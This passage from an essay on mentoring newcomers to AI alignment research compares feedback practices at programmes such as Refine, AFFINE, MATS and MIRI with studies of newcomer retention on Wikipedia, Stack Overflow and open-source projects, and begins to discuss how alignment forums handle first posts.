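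Wentworth also ran an exercise with the opposite rule. In a conjecture workshop, one person tries to turn an intuition into a mathematical claim while a partner helps. The partner may keep asking for concrete examples but must not steer, suggest failures or add ideas, because Wentworth thinks it is easy to accidentally destroy a vague intuition and replace it with somebody else's. So his trainees attacked plans they could state in a line but protected ideas they couldn't yet state. The experiments on brainstorming and Van Nostrand's experience also seemed to support this approach.

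The protected exercise went worse for Rohan's group. Wentworth said it was the only workshop he had really got wrong. Many participants formally defined a concept but never claimed anything about it, so there was nothing to test. He blamed his instructions, because he hadn't stressed that a conjecture needs some properties to assume and others to derive.

### Learning to predict a mentor's objections

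A "shoulder adviser" is an imagined version of a real person that comments on one's ideas. Wentworth spent two days of the summer programme on an exercise to "train a shoulder John", in which participants learned to predict his objections, and a third day on the same exercise with Yudkowsky. On these days he gave participants far more feedback than usual and told them it was meant to help them build a "John model".

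Kulveit objected that many people had already done this with Yudkowsky and ended up thinking in a crude version of his concepts. This concern goes beyond deference, because someone can reject a mentor's conclusion and still describe every problem in the mentor's terms. Kulveit thought the most important part of such training might be keeping the adviser at a distance from one's own thinking.

Wentworth answered that he had chosen the shoulder-adviser framing for this reason. He admitted that the trainee's ability to predict his disagreement was not quite direct evidence that anyone had kept separate concepts. A mentor could test Kulveit's concern by asking a trainee to explain the objection without the mentor's vocabulary, or to name a problem that the vocabulary describes badly.

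Wentworth's "very tentative" impression was that the programme saved the median participant about three of the five years he thinks newcomers need. The programme lasted three months and included only three weeks of training. He based his estimate on the participants' project ideas, which seemed to him about as good as those of a typical person three years further along. But he had just spent days teaching them what he would object to, so his impression can't show whether they had become better researchers or better at bringing him ideas he wouldn't object to.

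He doesn't recommend that most groups copy the shoulder exercises, because they took so much of his and Yudkowsky's time. He also wrote that he had no idea whether any of the workshops taught lasting skills. When somebody asked how a shared house for new researchers could track progress, he suggested counting how often people change projects, since those who learn something usually change what they work on. He added that the measure would stop working if people tried to score well on it.

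Near the end of six weeks of exercises, each participant in Rohan's group presented a plan on an online stage, and Wentworth gave his verdict in front of everyone. Rohan found this fun, although he thought he would have learned more if his plan had been more concrete. He said most of the value came from incidental remarks of the kind Wentworth also makes in his posts. The public criticism does not seem to have harmed him, but by then he knew Wentworth and had watched others go through the same thing.

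### Refine

Adam Shimi, who had defended productive mistakes, was able to test his ideas in 2022 when he ran Refine, an incubator meant to produce independent researchers with radically different agendas. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* reports that none of the five participants became such a researcher. Two were pursuing their own research, but it was not radically different from existing approaches. One was still working out an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt unready to work on alignment directly.

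All five said that they would highly recommend the programme and that it was more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Together they had published about 25 posts. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that participants understood the problem deeply by the end, but other researchers were negative, and some participants had worked in alignment before they arrived.

Shimi thought the trouble began with recruitment. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so the applicants resembled one another, and he had no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have put more weight on choosing people who generate their own ideas, can change their minds and can tolerate the strain of independent research. Every participant needed to improve in at least one of these areas.

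He also blamed the programme. It consisted mostly of discussions of his own ideas about how to do research, along with feedback on participants' proposals. He came to think it should have started with a tour of the field, explicit exercises and "an early focus on poking as many holes as possible in models of alignment". Mentors would then have spent less effort translating participants' ideas into something relevant to the problem.

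This is notable coming from someone who thinks the field should be kinder to flawed ideas. Early hole-poking probably would not have helped Refine meet its target, because Wentworth uses the same activity to make people converge, and Shimi wanted them to diverge. Hole-poking might have given participants sounder agendas that looked even more like everyone else's. Shimi also came to doubt the target itself, because creating new researchers leaves them with the hard question of what to do about alignment. He planned no further cohorts.

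In a footnote, Shimi says that praise from alignment researchers is particularly strong evidence because of "the base negativity of the field". An example with invented percentages shows why. Suppose researchers praise 20% of good ideas and 5% of bad ones, and criticise the rest. Praise then multiplies the odds that an idea is good by 20/5, or 4. Criticism multiplies them by 80/95, or about 0.84, which hardly changes them. When critics object to nearly everything, a newcomer can learn little from the fact that somebody objected, so the reasons for the objection matter more.

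### AFFINE

AFFINE's first alignment seminar, held in 2026, was a month-long retreat for 30 people, most with a background in science or engineering. Its organisers think grants and short programmes push newcomers towards small problems where they can produce something visible within months. They wanted participants to think about the whole problem of aligning a superintelligent system, and they promised not to judge anyone on output or how many concepts they learned.

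The participants didn't believe the organisers. According to the organisers, people tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted and do that instead. The participants had some reason to, since selective programmes usually judge people, and organisers decide whom to invite back or recommend. A mentor who tells someone hoping for a reference that "there are no bad ideas here" has the same problem.

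The organisers eventually dealt with this by telling participants that they wanted ambitious theoretical work, with no experiments and no problems that anyone could make much headway on in a month. They believe this worked, though they say they can't measure it, and point to how often people filled the whiteboards instead of reading or writing papers. People who are told the goal are still judged, but they don't have to guess the criteria, and this goal rules out the small, polished result that they might otherwise have felt obliged to produce.

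AFFINE had mentors, among them Kulveit, but participants learned mostly from one another. An app let them mark topics they were willing to explain, and others could book a session. The organisers said they chose this approach because there aren't enough good mentors and because they thought working under one doesn't encourage the initiative they wanted. With peer teaching, someone who is told in the morning that their plan fails may be the expert on another subject that afternoon, so they have less reason to conclude that the group doesn't need them.

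For the next seminar, the organisers plan to introduce the hard problems at the start, add workshops on skills such as the builder-breaker method, give each participant a mentor as a point of contact, and schedule fewer activities. Shimi had come to a similar view about Refine. Both programmes began by giving newcomers room to explore, and their organisers later wished they had shown people the known difficulties sooner.

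### Working with Nate Soares

The most detailed accounts of a mentorship that went badly for some of those involved come from MIRI. Thomas Kwa worked there from September 2022 to September 2023 in a small team with Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and, later, others. Soares mentored the team loosely. In the conversation *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), Kwa says he learned to think more concretely about how minds work, but was frustrated and underwhelmed by what the team produced.

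Kwa says that Soares became visibly distressed and sad when he thought somebody had misunderstood or taken a wrong approach, and that the team learned to express less disagreement as a result. Kwa had many disagreements with Soares and thought Soares could probably have persuaded him on about a third of them. But he was too afraid to bring them all up, and expected that Soares would despair and stop talking to him if he did. Kwa doesn't describe insults, so a mentor can silence people without any contempt and lose the chance to convince them.

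Kwa also mistook Soares's permission for a recommendation. He asked Soares which projects he would approve of outside the team's main direction, and they thought of two. Kwa worked on them intermittently for a few months without much progress. When he went back for advice, Soares said he had never been excited about either, and had only meant that they might not be totally useless if Kwa felt drawn to them. Soares remembers being clear that he didn't see how such projects would help.

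Near the end of the project, Buck Shlegeris also pointed out enough problems with the team's research and their reasons for doing it that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. Shlegeris's main point was that the team's ideas were not different enough from those of other computer scientists for them to make many easy discoveries. Kwa's account supports the case for fast, blunt feedback. He wanted more criticism of the project's basic premise, but he also wanted the person giving it to show less despair.

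His colleagues had different experiences. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. He especially valued Soares telling the team when its research was going wrong. But he thought communication problems had roughly halved the project's speed. Hebbar was still excited about a research direction that he said he wouldn't have found without Soares.

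Barnett's view was mixed. He thought the team had often lost months on work that Soares didn't consider promising, and that this was avoidable. He had also learned to put on what he called his "Nate-hat" and see why a proposal would break. He could predict his mentor's objections before he knew whether he agreed with them, which is close to what Kulveit feared. But Barnett had noticed the difference, and afterwards he was stepping back to work out what he himself believed.

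When Kwa's team showed Soares the conversation, he said he had been reluctant to spend much time on mentoring, and that Hebbar had proposed occasional attention as a compromise, which they tried somewhat grudgingly. Kwa thought the team had no better option at the start, because the point of the project was to understand how Soares thinks.

Alex Turner described a harsher experience in *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa’s MIRI Research Experience*, saying that Soares had "bulldozed" him in a conversation and that this punctured his excitement for doing alignment theory. Soares later told him he was sorry about it, and about not having explained his way of communicating beforehand. In the same discussion, Soares wrote that he thought each person in such difficulties breaks rules the other considers basic, but that he bore more of the responsibility because he was more senior. He didn't recall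 getting frustrated in that way with Kwa's team, but said his conversations with them had caused him despair, which fits what Kwa saw.

Turner thought people with an unusually rough style should at least warn others in advance. But he doubted that a warning was enough, because many people, including him, aren't good at leaving a conversation once it starts to feel bad. A mentor who gives such a warning therefore also has to watch for signs that the conversation is going badly, and be the one who offers to stop.

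Wentworth recommends practising on famous problems that everyone else has failed to solve, and suggests that trainees picture someone they really dislike telling them condescendingly that they will never succeed. This contempt is only imagined, and it comes from someone whose opinion the trainee already discounts. Turner, by contrast, was talking to a leading researcher in the field he wanted to work in, whose opinion he had good reason to take seriously.

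### Team Shard

Turner now mentors newcomers. He and Alex Cloud run Team Shard, a group within MATS. Each meets every scholar for about 45 minutes a week, and the whole team has a weekly lunch together. On their recruitment page for summer 2026, one former scholar says that Turner's calmness makes it feel "easy and low-risk to have lots of ideas" and to change direction often. Another says that Turner encouraged them to take their ideas seriously and develop them.

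These testimonials come from an advertisement, so they show what the mentors want applicants to expect. A scholar who found the team discouraging wouldn't appear there. Turner and Cloud also don't say how they tell someone that an idea has failed, though people who change direction often must be learning that some of their ideas have.

Soares talked to Kwa's team for about four hours a day in one week out of six, or about 20 hours every six weeks, assuming a five-day week. A Team Shard scholar gets about nine hours of individual meetings in the same period. But someone on Kwa's team who misunderstood Soares on the last day of a meeting week could spend five weeks on the mistake before they next spoke, while a Team Shard scholar would find out within a week. Kwa thought a short weekly meeting would have been better, but Soares had said he would find that harder.

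In winter 2022–23, MATS also had support staff, other than the mentors, who regularly met scholars one to one to help with research strategy and get them unstuck. MATS called this support "airgapped", presumably because what a scholar said there did not reach the mentor. Kwa might have told such a person about the disagreements he was afraid to raise. The curriculum MATS described in 2023 included both the builder-breaker method and "babble and prune", so scholars practised attacking plans as well as generating ideas without judging them.

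### What satisfaction scores leave out

By 2026, MATS was running a few times a year. For one earlier round, in summer 2023, MATS published ratings that can stand beside those from the other programmes:

| Programme | What participants did | Who criticised them | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth's group, 2022 | Game tree, shoulder exercises, team projects | Mostly peers, with a few days of intensive feedback from Wentworth | About three years saved, in his opinion |
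| Refine, 2022 | Developed their own research agendas | Shimi and other alignment researchers | 0 of 5 met the target; all 5 would highly recommend it |
| MATS, summer 2023 | Three months of study and research | 15 mentors for 60 scholars | Mentors rated 8/10; likelihood of recommending MATS 8.9/10 |
| AFFINE, 2026 | Talks, peer teaching, open discussion | Peers and mentors | Recommendation 9.1/10; effect on their model of alignment 8.6; on long-term productivity 8; on mental state 8.1 |

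Every programme that asked its participants for ratings got high marks, including Refine, which failed by its own standard. Refine's participants could honestly recommend it because they had made friends in the field and worked more productively. High ratings therefore don't show that a programme produced the ideas it was meant to produce. AFFINE's organisers were suspicious of their own figures, writing that staring at such numbers for long enough is a way of fooling oneself.

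The scores come mostly from people who finished. Suppose 25 of AFFINE's 30 participants had answered and given an average of 9.1, while the other five would have given 5. The average for all 30 would be (25 × 9.1 + 5 × 5) / 30, or about 8.4. That is still high, so missing answers alone probably don't explain the good ratings. A larger gap is that the scores leave out people who never took part, such as those who gave up after a harsh reply and didn't apply, or who applied and were rejected.

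None of these programmes had a comparison group either. MATS came closest by asking scholars how much their technical skills had improved compared with what they would otherwise have done that summer. They rated the improvement 7.2 out of 10. This is more useful than asking whether they enjoyed the programme, but they had to imagine the alternative, and people who have just spent three months on something have a reason to believe it was worthwhile.

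The ratings also don't separate the effect of feedback from that of the rest of the programme. AFFINE's participants spent a month with clever people who shared their interests, with buffet breakfasts and volleyball, and a month later they were still in touch with an average of 7.3 of the others. They might have given the same ratings to a seminar with much harsher criticism, or with none. An average can also hide the newcomers who matter most here. Gillen and Kwa would have rated the same mentor very differently, and the average of their scores wouldn't show that.

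A programme with more suitable applicants than places could learn much more about its effects by choosing at random among those it finds hardest to rank. A year later, it would contact everyone in that group, including those who didn't get a place and those who had left the field, and ask several researchers who disagree about alignment to judge their work without knowing who had attended. This would measure the effect of the programme as a whole. To measure the effect of feedback, the programme would also have to assign mentors different ways of giving it.

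### Practices for a mentor

For now a mentor has to rely on individual cases. They suggest several things that cost little:

- **Meet every week, even briefly.** A misunderstanding then lasts days instead of weeks.
- **Grade your enthusiasm.** "I would work on this myself", "I wouldn't, but you may learn something" and "I think this is a dead end" are hard to confuse. "That could be interesting" can mean any of them.
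- **Say what you are judging.** If a reference or a place in the next round depends on the work, tell the newcomer, because they will assume so anyway.
- **Let peers attack the plan first.** Give them a few written failure stories beforehand, so that they know what to look for.
- **Bring in an outside critic within the first month.** Choose somebody who disagrees with you about which research is promising, and ask whether the project should exist at all.
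- **Ask for a reply to your objection.** Have the newcomer make the best case against it, then ask separately whether they believe that case.
- **Name another person they can go to.** It should be someone who has no say in their future and won't repeat what they hear.

Feedback can go wrong without anyone complaining, so the mentor also has to watch how the newcomer behaves. Someone who disagrees less every week may be learning, or may have noticed that disagreement upsets the mentor. To find out which, the mentor can ask them to explain a criticism of their plan in their own words and describe a plan it wouldn't apply to. Someone who has only given in will find this difficult.

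Another warning sign is a newcomer who brings only finished work, which suggests that they are keeping their doubtful ideas to themselves or saving them for someone they feel safer with. Changing projects is harder to interpret. A newcomer who drops an idea after finding a flaw in it is making the kind of progress Wentworth would count, but one who drops each idea at the mentor's first sign of disapproval will change projects just as often. The mentor can tell them apart only by asking why they changed.

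## What first replies do to retention elsewhere

Wikipedia, Stack Overflow (a site where programmers answer each other's questions) and many open-source software projects keep public records of what each newcomer first contributed, how others responded, and whether the newcomer came back. Researchers can use these records to count the newcomers who left. Alignment has no comparable records, and a mentor who asks people why they changed projects hears only from those who are still in the field.

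Most of this evidence is observational, though a few researchers have randomly assigned newcomers a better reception than they would otherwise have had. Insulting newcomers at random would be unethical, so the evidence about kindness is stronger than the evidence about hostility.

### Reverts on Wikipedia

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and anyone else can revert the edit. A revert restores the article's previous version, which removes the newcomer's work. This is closer to a plain refusal than to harsh criticism, because the person who reverts may be polite or say nothing.

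*Don't Bite the Newbies* (Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl, 2011) compared 200,000 Wikipedia edits that another editor had reverted with 200,000 that nobody had, excluding vandalism and using only one edit per person. In the following week, people whose edits had survived became more active, by about 0.3 standard deviations, while people whose edits had been reverted became less active, by about 0.1. Reverted editors also had roughly half the odds of still editing eight weeks later. Halving the odds would lower a 60% chance of staying to about 43%.

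Editors with more than a year's experience returned to normal within two weeks of a revert, while editors in their first month still hadn't after four weeks. Editors reverted by a beginner recovered within two weeks, but those reverted by a veteran didn't recover within the four weeks of the study. This resembles Kim and Kim's result that criticism from above does more harm than criticism from below. But Halfaker and colleagues couldn't rule out that veterans are also better at recognising people who were never going to be useful.

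Reverted editors who stayed seemed to learn from the experience. The share of their edits that others reverted fell by about 4 percentage points, from roughly 11%. Part of the drop came from caution, since they changed fewer words per edit and were less likely to remove long-standing text. To account for this, the researchers measured productivity as the number of words each person added per day multiplied by the number of later revisions those words survived. On this measure, reverted editors improved more than the others, even when the average included people who had left. The gain was largest for beginners and smaller for editors who were already very productive. The researchers concluded that reverts do Wikipedia more good than harm.

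That conclusion depends on a four-week window. A newcomer who leaves in the first month might otherwise have kept writing for years, but the calculation includes only the first few weeks of that loss.

### Good-faith newcomers

Bad contributions attract harsh replies, and people who make bad contributions may have been about to leave anyway. Suppose 100 careful and 100 careless newcomers arrive, and 40% of the careful and 10% of the careless will return whatever anyone says to them. If 20 of the careful and 60 of the careless get harsh replies, about 18% of those 80 people return, compared with 30% of the other 120. The replies had no effect in this example, but a researcher who saw only the totals might blame them for the difference.

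Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, dealt with this problem by judging the newcomers themselves. They took 100 newcomers from every half-year between 2001 and 2011 and, with help from Wikipedia volunteers, read what each had done in their first sitting, without seeing the dates. The readers sorted newcomers into four groups: vandals, people doing damage for fun, people trying to help but failing, and people making valuable contributions. They often disagreed about the exact group, so the researchers merged the first two groups and merged the last two into a single group of good-faith newcomers. About 94% of the ratings then matched the majority's.

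The English Wikipedia's active editors peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined. The share of newcomers acting in good faith was roughly steady from 2006, so newcomers had not become much worse. But between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of good-faith newcomers who had an edit from their first session reverted rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share still editing two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%.

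First-day reverts can explain only a small part of the fall in retention. They affected an extra 12 newcomers in every 100. Even if every reverted newcomer had left as a result, retention would have fallen by about 3 percentage points, but it fell by 14. Later reverts and deleted articles may account for some of the rest. Halfaker and colleagues also found that retention declined over the years for reasons their measures of rejection didn't capture.

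Among 1,708 good-faith newcomers, those with a reverted edit had about 40% lower odds of staying, and those whose new article was deleted had about 55% lower odds, after adjusting for the year and how much each person had edited. Newcomers who received a message from another editor had about twice the odds of staying. That last figure probably overstates the messages' effect, because people who stay longer have more time to receive one.

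The way Wikipedia rejected people was also changing. Volunteers had built software to fight vandalism, including Huggle, which shows users suspicious edits one at a time and lets them undo each with a click. When reverted newcomers tried to discuss the decision on the article's talk page, as Wikipedia recommends, editors who had reverted them by hand answered 56% of the time in 2010, compared with 7% for Huggle users. Newcomers reverted with such tools also seemed less likely to stay than other reverted newcomers, but the estimate is so imprecise that the extra harm could be anywhere from close to zero to very large.

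The software saved reviewers time, as a link to a standard objection does in alignment. A newcomer can learn from a prewritten warning or a link if someone is there to answer when the newcomer says the objection doesn't fit. In *Defense Mechanism or Socialization Tactic?*, Geiger, Halfaker and colleagues (2012) tested different wordings of the prewritten warnings that new editors received after a rejection, and found that the best approach depended on why the person had joined.

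### Toxic comments

A toxic comment is closer to harsh critique than a revert is, because it is aimed at the person, while a revert removes their work. In *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023) used an algorithm to identify toxic comments among all 57 million comments on editors' personal talk pages in six languages. They matched people who had received a toxic comment with people who had received an ordinary one and had been equally active over the previous 100 days.

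In the 100 days after a toxic comment, editors on the English Wikipedia were active on 1.2 fewer days than the comparison would predict. The loss ranged from 0.3 days on the Italian edition to 1.9 on the French, and was larger for nastier comments. This is a minor setback for an established editor, but newcomers are much closer to leaving. On the English Wikipedia, 47% of people leave after their first edit, compared with 0.7% after their hundredth. People who received a toxic comment after their first or second edit were 1.8 times less likely to continue than people who didn't. If 53% would normally continue, about 29% would continue after a toxic comment.

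The 24-point gap is the largest in any of these studies, and the least certain. Smirnov and colleagues point out that a wider quarrel elsewhere on Wikipedia could lead to both the insult and the departure. The preprint was titled *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, but the published title replaced "reduce" with "are associated with". In the researchers' simulation of a Wikipedia where every comment was toxic, almost no editors remained in the long run, but the simulation assumes that toxic comments cause the whole difference in departures.

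In a 2015 survey of 3,845 Wikipedians, 20% of those who had witnessed harassment said they had stopped contributing for a while, and 5% said they had stopped altogether. The 5% figure may be too low, because people who had left for good were presumably less likely to answer the survey.

The study also can't show whether a newcomer who reads a blunt comment, such as "this edit is wrong, and here is why", is more likely to leave than one who reads something friendly. It counted every comment that wasn't toxic as ordinary, including thanks, routine questions and polite criticism.

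### Criticism and approval at random

In *Effects of Peer Feedback on Contribution* (2013), Haiyi Zhu and colleagues randomly varied the feedback that Wikipedia editors received on articles they had created. Some of it was positive, some negative, some directive (telling the editor what to do next) and some sociable. Negative and directive feedback led editors to work more on the article, while positive and sociable feedback increased their general motivation to contribute. A mentor who wants a newcomer to fix a plan and stay in the field may therefore need to give both kinds of feedback.

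In the largest recent experiment, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026, *Good Question!*) gave one or two anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions on Stack Overflow between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. They followed 22,856 people, each with one question. Within four weeks, 28.8% of those with an upvote had asked another question, compared with 27.1% of the rest, and 18.4% had answered somebody else's question, compared with 16.3%. A second upvote made no detectable difference. In a separate 2025 experiment, which Wachs and colleagues cite, upvotes on answers led people who were already answering questions to answer about 15% more.

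First-time posters reacted to the upvote much as experienced users did, although they were far less likely to come back. About 21% of first-time posters without an upvote posted again within four weeks, compared with about 42% of other users. Slag, de Waard and Bacchelli called people who post once "one-day flies" in a 2015 paper. Many of them may have left satisfied, since someone who wanted one bug fixed has no reason to return after fixing it. A newcomer with a plan for aligning AI is in a different position, because nobody can give them an answer that fully solves their problem.

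The upvote also moved questions up the site's rankings, where more people saw them. Questions given the upvote were about 9 percentage points more likely to get a new answer. The researchers estimate that getting an answer could explain at most about a fifth of the increase in asking, but perhaps two-thirds of the increase in answering other people's questions. After twelve weeks, the increase in asking had faded, while the increase in answering had shrunk but not disappeared. Among people who received no upvote, those who got an answer were much more likely to take part again, but those who got extra views and no answer were not. So a reply with some substance probably does more than a sign of approval to turn a newcomer into a contributor.

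About a third of the questions the researchers meant to study dropped out, mostly because somebody deleted them, and questions without an upvote dropped out more often. On the most pessimistic assumption about the missing people, the increase in posting of any kind shrinks from 2.7 percentage points to 0.2. The experiment also tested only upvotes, so it doesn't show whether a downvote drives away more or fewer people than an upvote brings back.

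### Asking people to be kinder

Some sites have tried to change how their members treat newcomers. Members of the German bargain-sharing site mydealz had a reputation for attacking beginners. One user told interviewers that people who worded a deal wrong were "stoned". In October 2016, the site began showing a notice above the comment box on each user's first deal. It identified the poster as new and suggested that readers "help out by posting tips or just thank them for their deal".

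Pethig, Hoehle and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior Toward Newcomers and Contributions to Online Communities*, compared newcomers before and after the change, using established members as a comparison group to account for other changes on the site. First deals received 54% more comments, and the comments were slightly more positive. The share of newcomers who posted another deal within a year rose by 3.7 percentage points, from 38%. Their later deals were no better. These deals got about as many votes as before, offered similar discounts and were no more likely to include a price comparison.

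Newcomers used to get more votes for their second deal than for their first, but this stopped after the notice appeared. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Pethig, Hoehle and colleagues, 2021), a draft of the study, concluded that readers had begun to hold back useful criticism. The published version explains the change better: readers had become more generous to first deals, while second deals were as popular as ever. The comments had not become less helpful either. A mentor who praises a first plan generously and marks the second one normally could also make the second look like no improvement.

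Pethig and colleagues also compared their result with an older observational study, in which newcomers who got a reply were 12 percentage points more likely to post again, more than three times their own estimate. The two sites differ, but some of the gap is probably because newcomers who attract replies are already more likely to post again, as in the example of the careful and careless newcomers.

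Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, tried something similar with less success. In August 2018 it began to mark posts by people in their first week with a "new contributor" label that reminded others to be considerate. Santos, Burghardt and colleagues (2020), in *Can Badges Foster a More Welcoming Culture on Q&A Boards?*, found that the share of first questions on Stack Overflow with a negative comment fell by about 1% in the first month. Over five months they found no clear change in negative comments and no change in how many newcomers came back. Negative comments fell by 5–11% on five smaller sites on the network, including those about travel and English, but these drops did not last either. Santos and colleagues suggest that regular users got used to the label.

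The mydealz notice may have worked better because it got newcomers many more replies, whereas the Stack Exchange label was mainly a request to watch one's tone. That explanation would fit the upvote experiment, in which answers mattered more than views. Nobody has tested the two notices on the same site, so differences between the sites' users could also explain the result.

Wikipedia's best-known attempt to support newcomers is the Teahouse, a page where new editors can ask experienced volunteers for help. *Tea & Sympathy* (Morgan, Bouterse and colleagues, 2013) describes how it began as a pilot project aimed particularly at newcomers from groups with few editors. In a controlled experiment published in 2018, Jonathan Morgan and Aaron Halfaker found that newcomers invited to the Teahouse were more likely to keep editing than those who weren't, in both the short and the long term. The experiment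 measured the effect of being invited, and many invited newcomers never visit, so the effect on those who do could be larger.

These results and three others that Pethig and colleagues summarise are:

| Intervention | Type of evidence | Effect on newcomers coming back |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous upvote on Stack Overflow (all users) | Random assignment | 38.8% posted again within four weeks, against 36.1% |
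| Symbolic award for new Wikipedia editors | Random assignment | Up 4 points in the following month |
| Invitation to the Teahouse | Controlled experiment | Higher in the short and long term |
| Notice about newcomers on mydealz | Before and after, compared with established members | Up 3.7 points within a year |
| Editing Wikipedia as a class assignment | Comparison with similar editors | 4.2% still editing after a year, against 2.1% |
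| "New contributor" label on Stack Overflow | Before and after, compared with the previous year | No detectable change |
| Game that teaches Wikipedia editing | Field experiment | No detectable change, although players liked it |

The game's popularity is another reason to distrust satisfaction scores.

For a month in their 2018 study, *"We Don't Do That Here"*, Denae Ford and colleagues sent newcomers who were about to ask a question on Stack Overflow to a chat room, where experienced users commented on their drafts before the public could see them. These mentors asked for missing context, tidied up code and explained the site's unwritten rules. The mentored questions scored about 50% higher on average than questions without mentoring. The higher scores don't show that more people came back, but they do show that newcomers can get detailed criticism and still do better when they post publicly.

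### First replies in open source

Open-source projects depend on strangers who offer changes to the code, and on maintainers who decide which to accept. Many newcomers used to introduce themselves on a project's mailing list. Carlos Jensen, Scott King and Victor Kuechler (2011) studied newcomers' first messages on eight lists belonging to four projects, including the image editor GIMP and the database PostgreSQL. Nearly 80% of the messages got a reply. Newcomers who got a reply quickly, especially within 48 hours, were more likely to take part again. Only 1.5% of the replies were rude or hostile, too few to measure how hostility affected newcomers.

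Igor Steinmacher and colleagues (2013), by contrast, found no evidence that getting no answer made newcomers leave. They examined five years of newcomers' first messages to Hadoop Common, part of a system for processing large amounts of data. Fewer than 20% of the newcomers became long-term contributors, and whether they stayed seemed to depend on who answered and what sort of answer it was. Both studies are correlational. Someone who asks a clear, interesting question gets a quick reply, but may have been more likely to stay anyway.

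A reviewer can refuse to accept a newcomer's code until the newcomer changes it. Carolyn Egelman and colleagues (2020) studied what they call pushback, when a reviewer blocks a change and the person who wrote it feels that the conflict has become needlessly personal. They surveyed 1,317 developers at one company and compared the answers with records of code reviews. Pushback was fairly rare but had bad consequences. Their automatic warning signs, such as a review that takes a long time, caught most of the bad experiences but also flagged many reviews that nobody had minded. A forum that used software to look for harsh critique would probably have the same problem, because a long argument can come from contempt or from two people taking an idea seriously.

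These were paid employees, who can't leave after one bad review as easily as volunteers can. Maintainers can also leave, and AI has severely tested their patience. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's reports of security flaws were worthless AI-generated text, and that only about 5% of all reports described real flaws. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws.

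This shows what happened to maintainers' workload, not how many honest newcomers they now turn away. Wikipedia's history suggests a reason to worry. Its editors built fast, impersonal tools to deal with vandals, and by 2010 they were using them for about 40% of their reverts of good-faith newcomers. A maintainer who has read twenty fluent but worthless reports will probably give the next stranger less time, even if that stranger wrote the report themselves and found a real flaw, and people who review alignment plans face the same temptation.

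### From edits to alignment ideas

The gentle interventions that worked mostly brought back 2 to 4 more people in every 100. The gap after toxic comments was about 24 in 100, but this is a correlation. If it is inflated as much as the estimate in the older study of replies seems to have been, the true effect would be about 8 in 100. The calculation for 100 newcomers assumed that harsh replies drive away 15, which is between 8 and 24. This supports the assumption only mildly, because the correction comes from a different website and a different kind of reply. Newcomers also tended to leave after reverts, which need not contain any contempt, so it is harder to be confident that blunt replies are much safer than harsh ones.

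Alignment researchers would struggle to repeat the Wikipedia work on good-faith newcomers. Wikipedia's volunteers could agree on whether somebody was trying to help, but they often disagreed about how well that person was doing, even though they were only judging encyclopedia edits. In alignment, Wentworth and Hubinger disagree about whether the most common first ideas are bad, so a researcher who wanted to compare equally promising newcomers would first have to take a side. Good faith is easier to recognise, so a study could include everyone who had plainly made an effort and have several researchers with different views rate their plans.

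Criticism may also teach alignment newcomers less than it teaches Wikipedia editors, or at least teach them more slowly. A reverted editor can try again in five minutes and see whether the next edit survives. Someone whose alignment plan fails may need weeks to produce another, and will again have to rely on a person's opinion of it. They are also usually more personally invested in the plan than a Wikipedia editor is in a single sentence.

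The most important difference is how easily one contributor can replace another. *Don't Bite the Newbies* could treat reverts as a net benefit because better work from the editors who stayed made up for the work of those who left. The same reasoning fails if alignment depends on a few people with unusual ideas. Average retention doesn't show whether such people are more or less likely than others to leave, which depends partly on how well talented people tolerate criticism.

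In the Wikipedia data, the most productive editors learned the least from a revert, and beginners learned the most. If the people who matter most to alignment are like the most productive editors, they probably learn less from criticism too. But an accomplished physicist who has just discovered alignment is a beginner in the field, and may learn more from it.

A forum could test some of this by ensuring that a random half of first posts get a careful reply. But to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the Stack Overflow upvote's, it would need about 5,000 newcomers in each half, far more than are likely to post alignment plans in a year. About 70 in each half would be enough to detect an effect as large as the gap after toxic comments on Wikipedia.

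## Handling first posts on alignment forums

Moderators of alignment forums can't wait for a trial with 10,000 newcomers, because new proposals arrive every day. They have to decide whether to publish each one, where to put it and how much of an answer it deserves, and chatbots have made these decisions harder.

### What happens to a first post

LessWrong moderators read each new user's first post and first comment before publishing them. According to *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, they look for a clear introduction, sound reasoning and some awareness of what others have written on the subject. They set a particularly high bar for newcomers who write about AI, because so many people now join to do so. Moderators have compared a first post to a job application.

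If the moderators reject a post, they put it on a public page without the username, usually with a reason. They explain in *New Rejected Content Section* that this lets anyone look for good posts they rejected by mistake, and that people who disagree with a decision can message the team.

Newcomers can't easily start on the Alignment Forum, a more selective site connected to LessWrong. Its administrators promote some LessWrong posts to it and may offer membership to people whose contributions they promote often. One researcher found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than a post onto the Alignment Forum.

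The EA Forum's moderators also check first posts and comments, mainly to stop spam. In *New start here*, a moderator advises newcomers that their first contribution probably shouldn't be a post, because the forum's norms take time to learn. Moderators can take a weak post off the front page and leave it on the writer's personal blog, where fewer people will see it.

Readers vote on public posts, and votes count for more when they come from people with a lot of karma, the points users earn from others' votes. Readers of LessWrong comments can vote separately on quality and agreement, but the guide describes only a single score for posts. A newcomer whose post falls to −5 therefore can't tell from the score whether readers thought it was false, badly written or already familiar. Low karma can also limit how often that person may post.

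### Rules for AI-written text

In its first policy on AI writing, LessWrong asked people to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, or 40 minutes on a 2,000-word proposal, and to avoid the usual chatbot style. In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the moderators admit that this was effectively a ban, which they had enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones.

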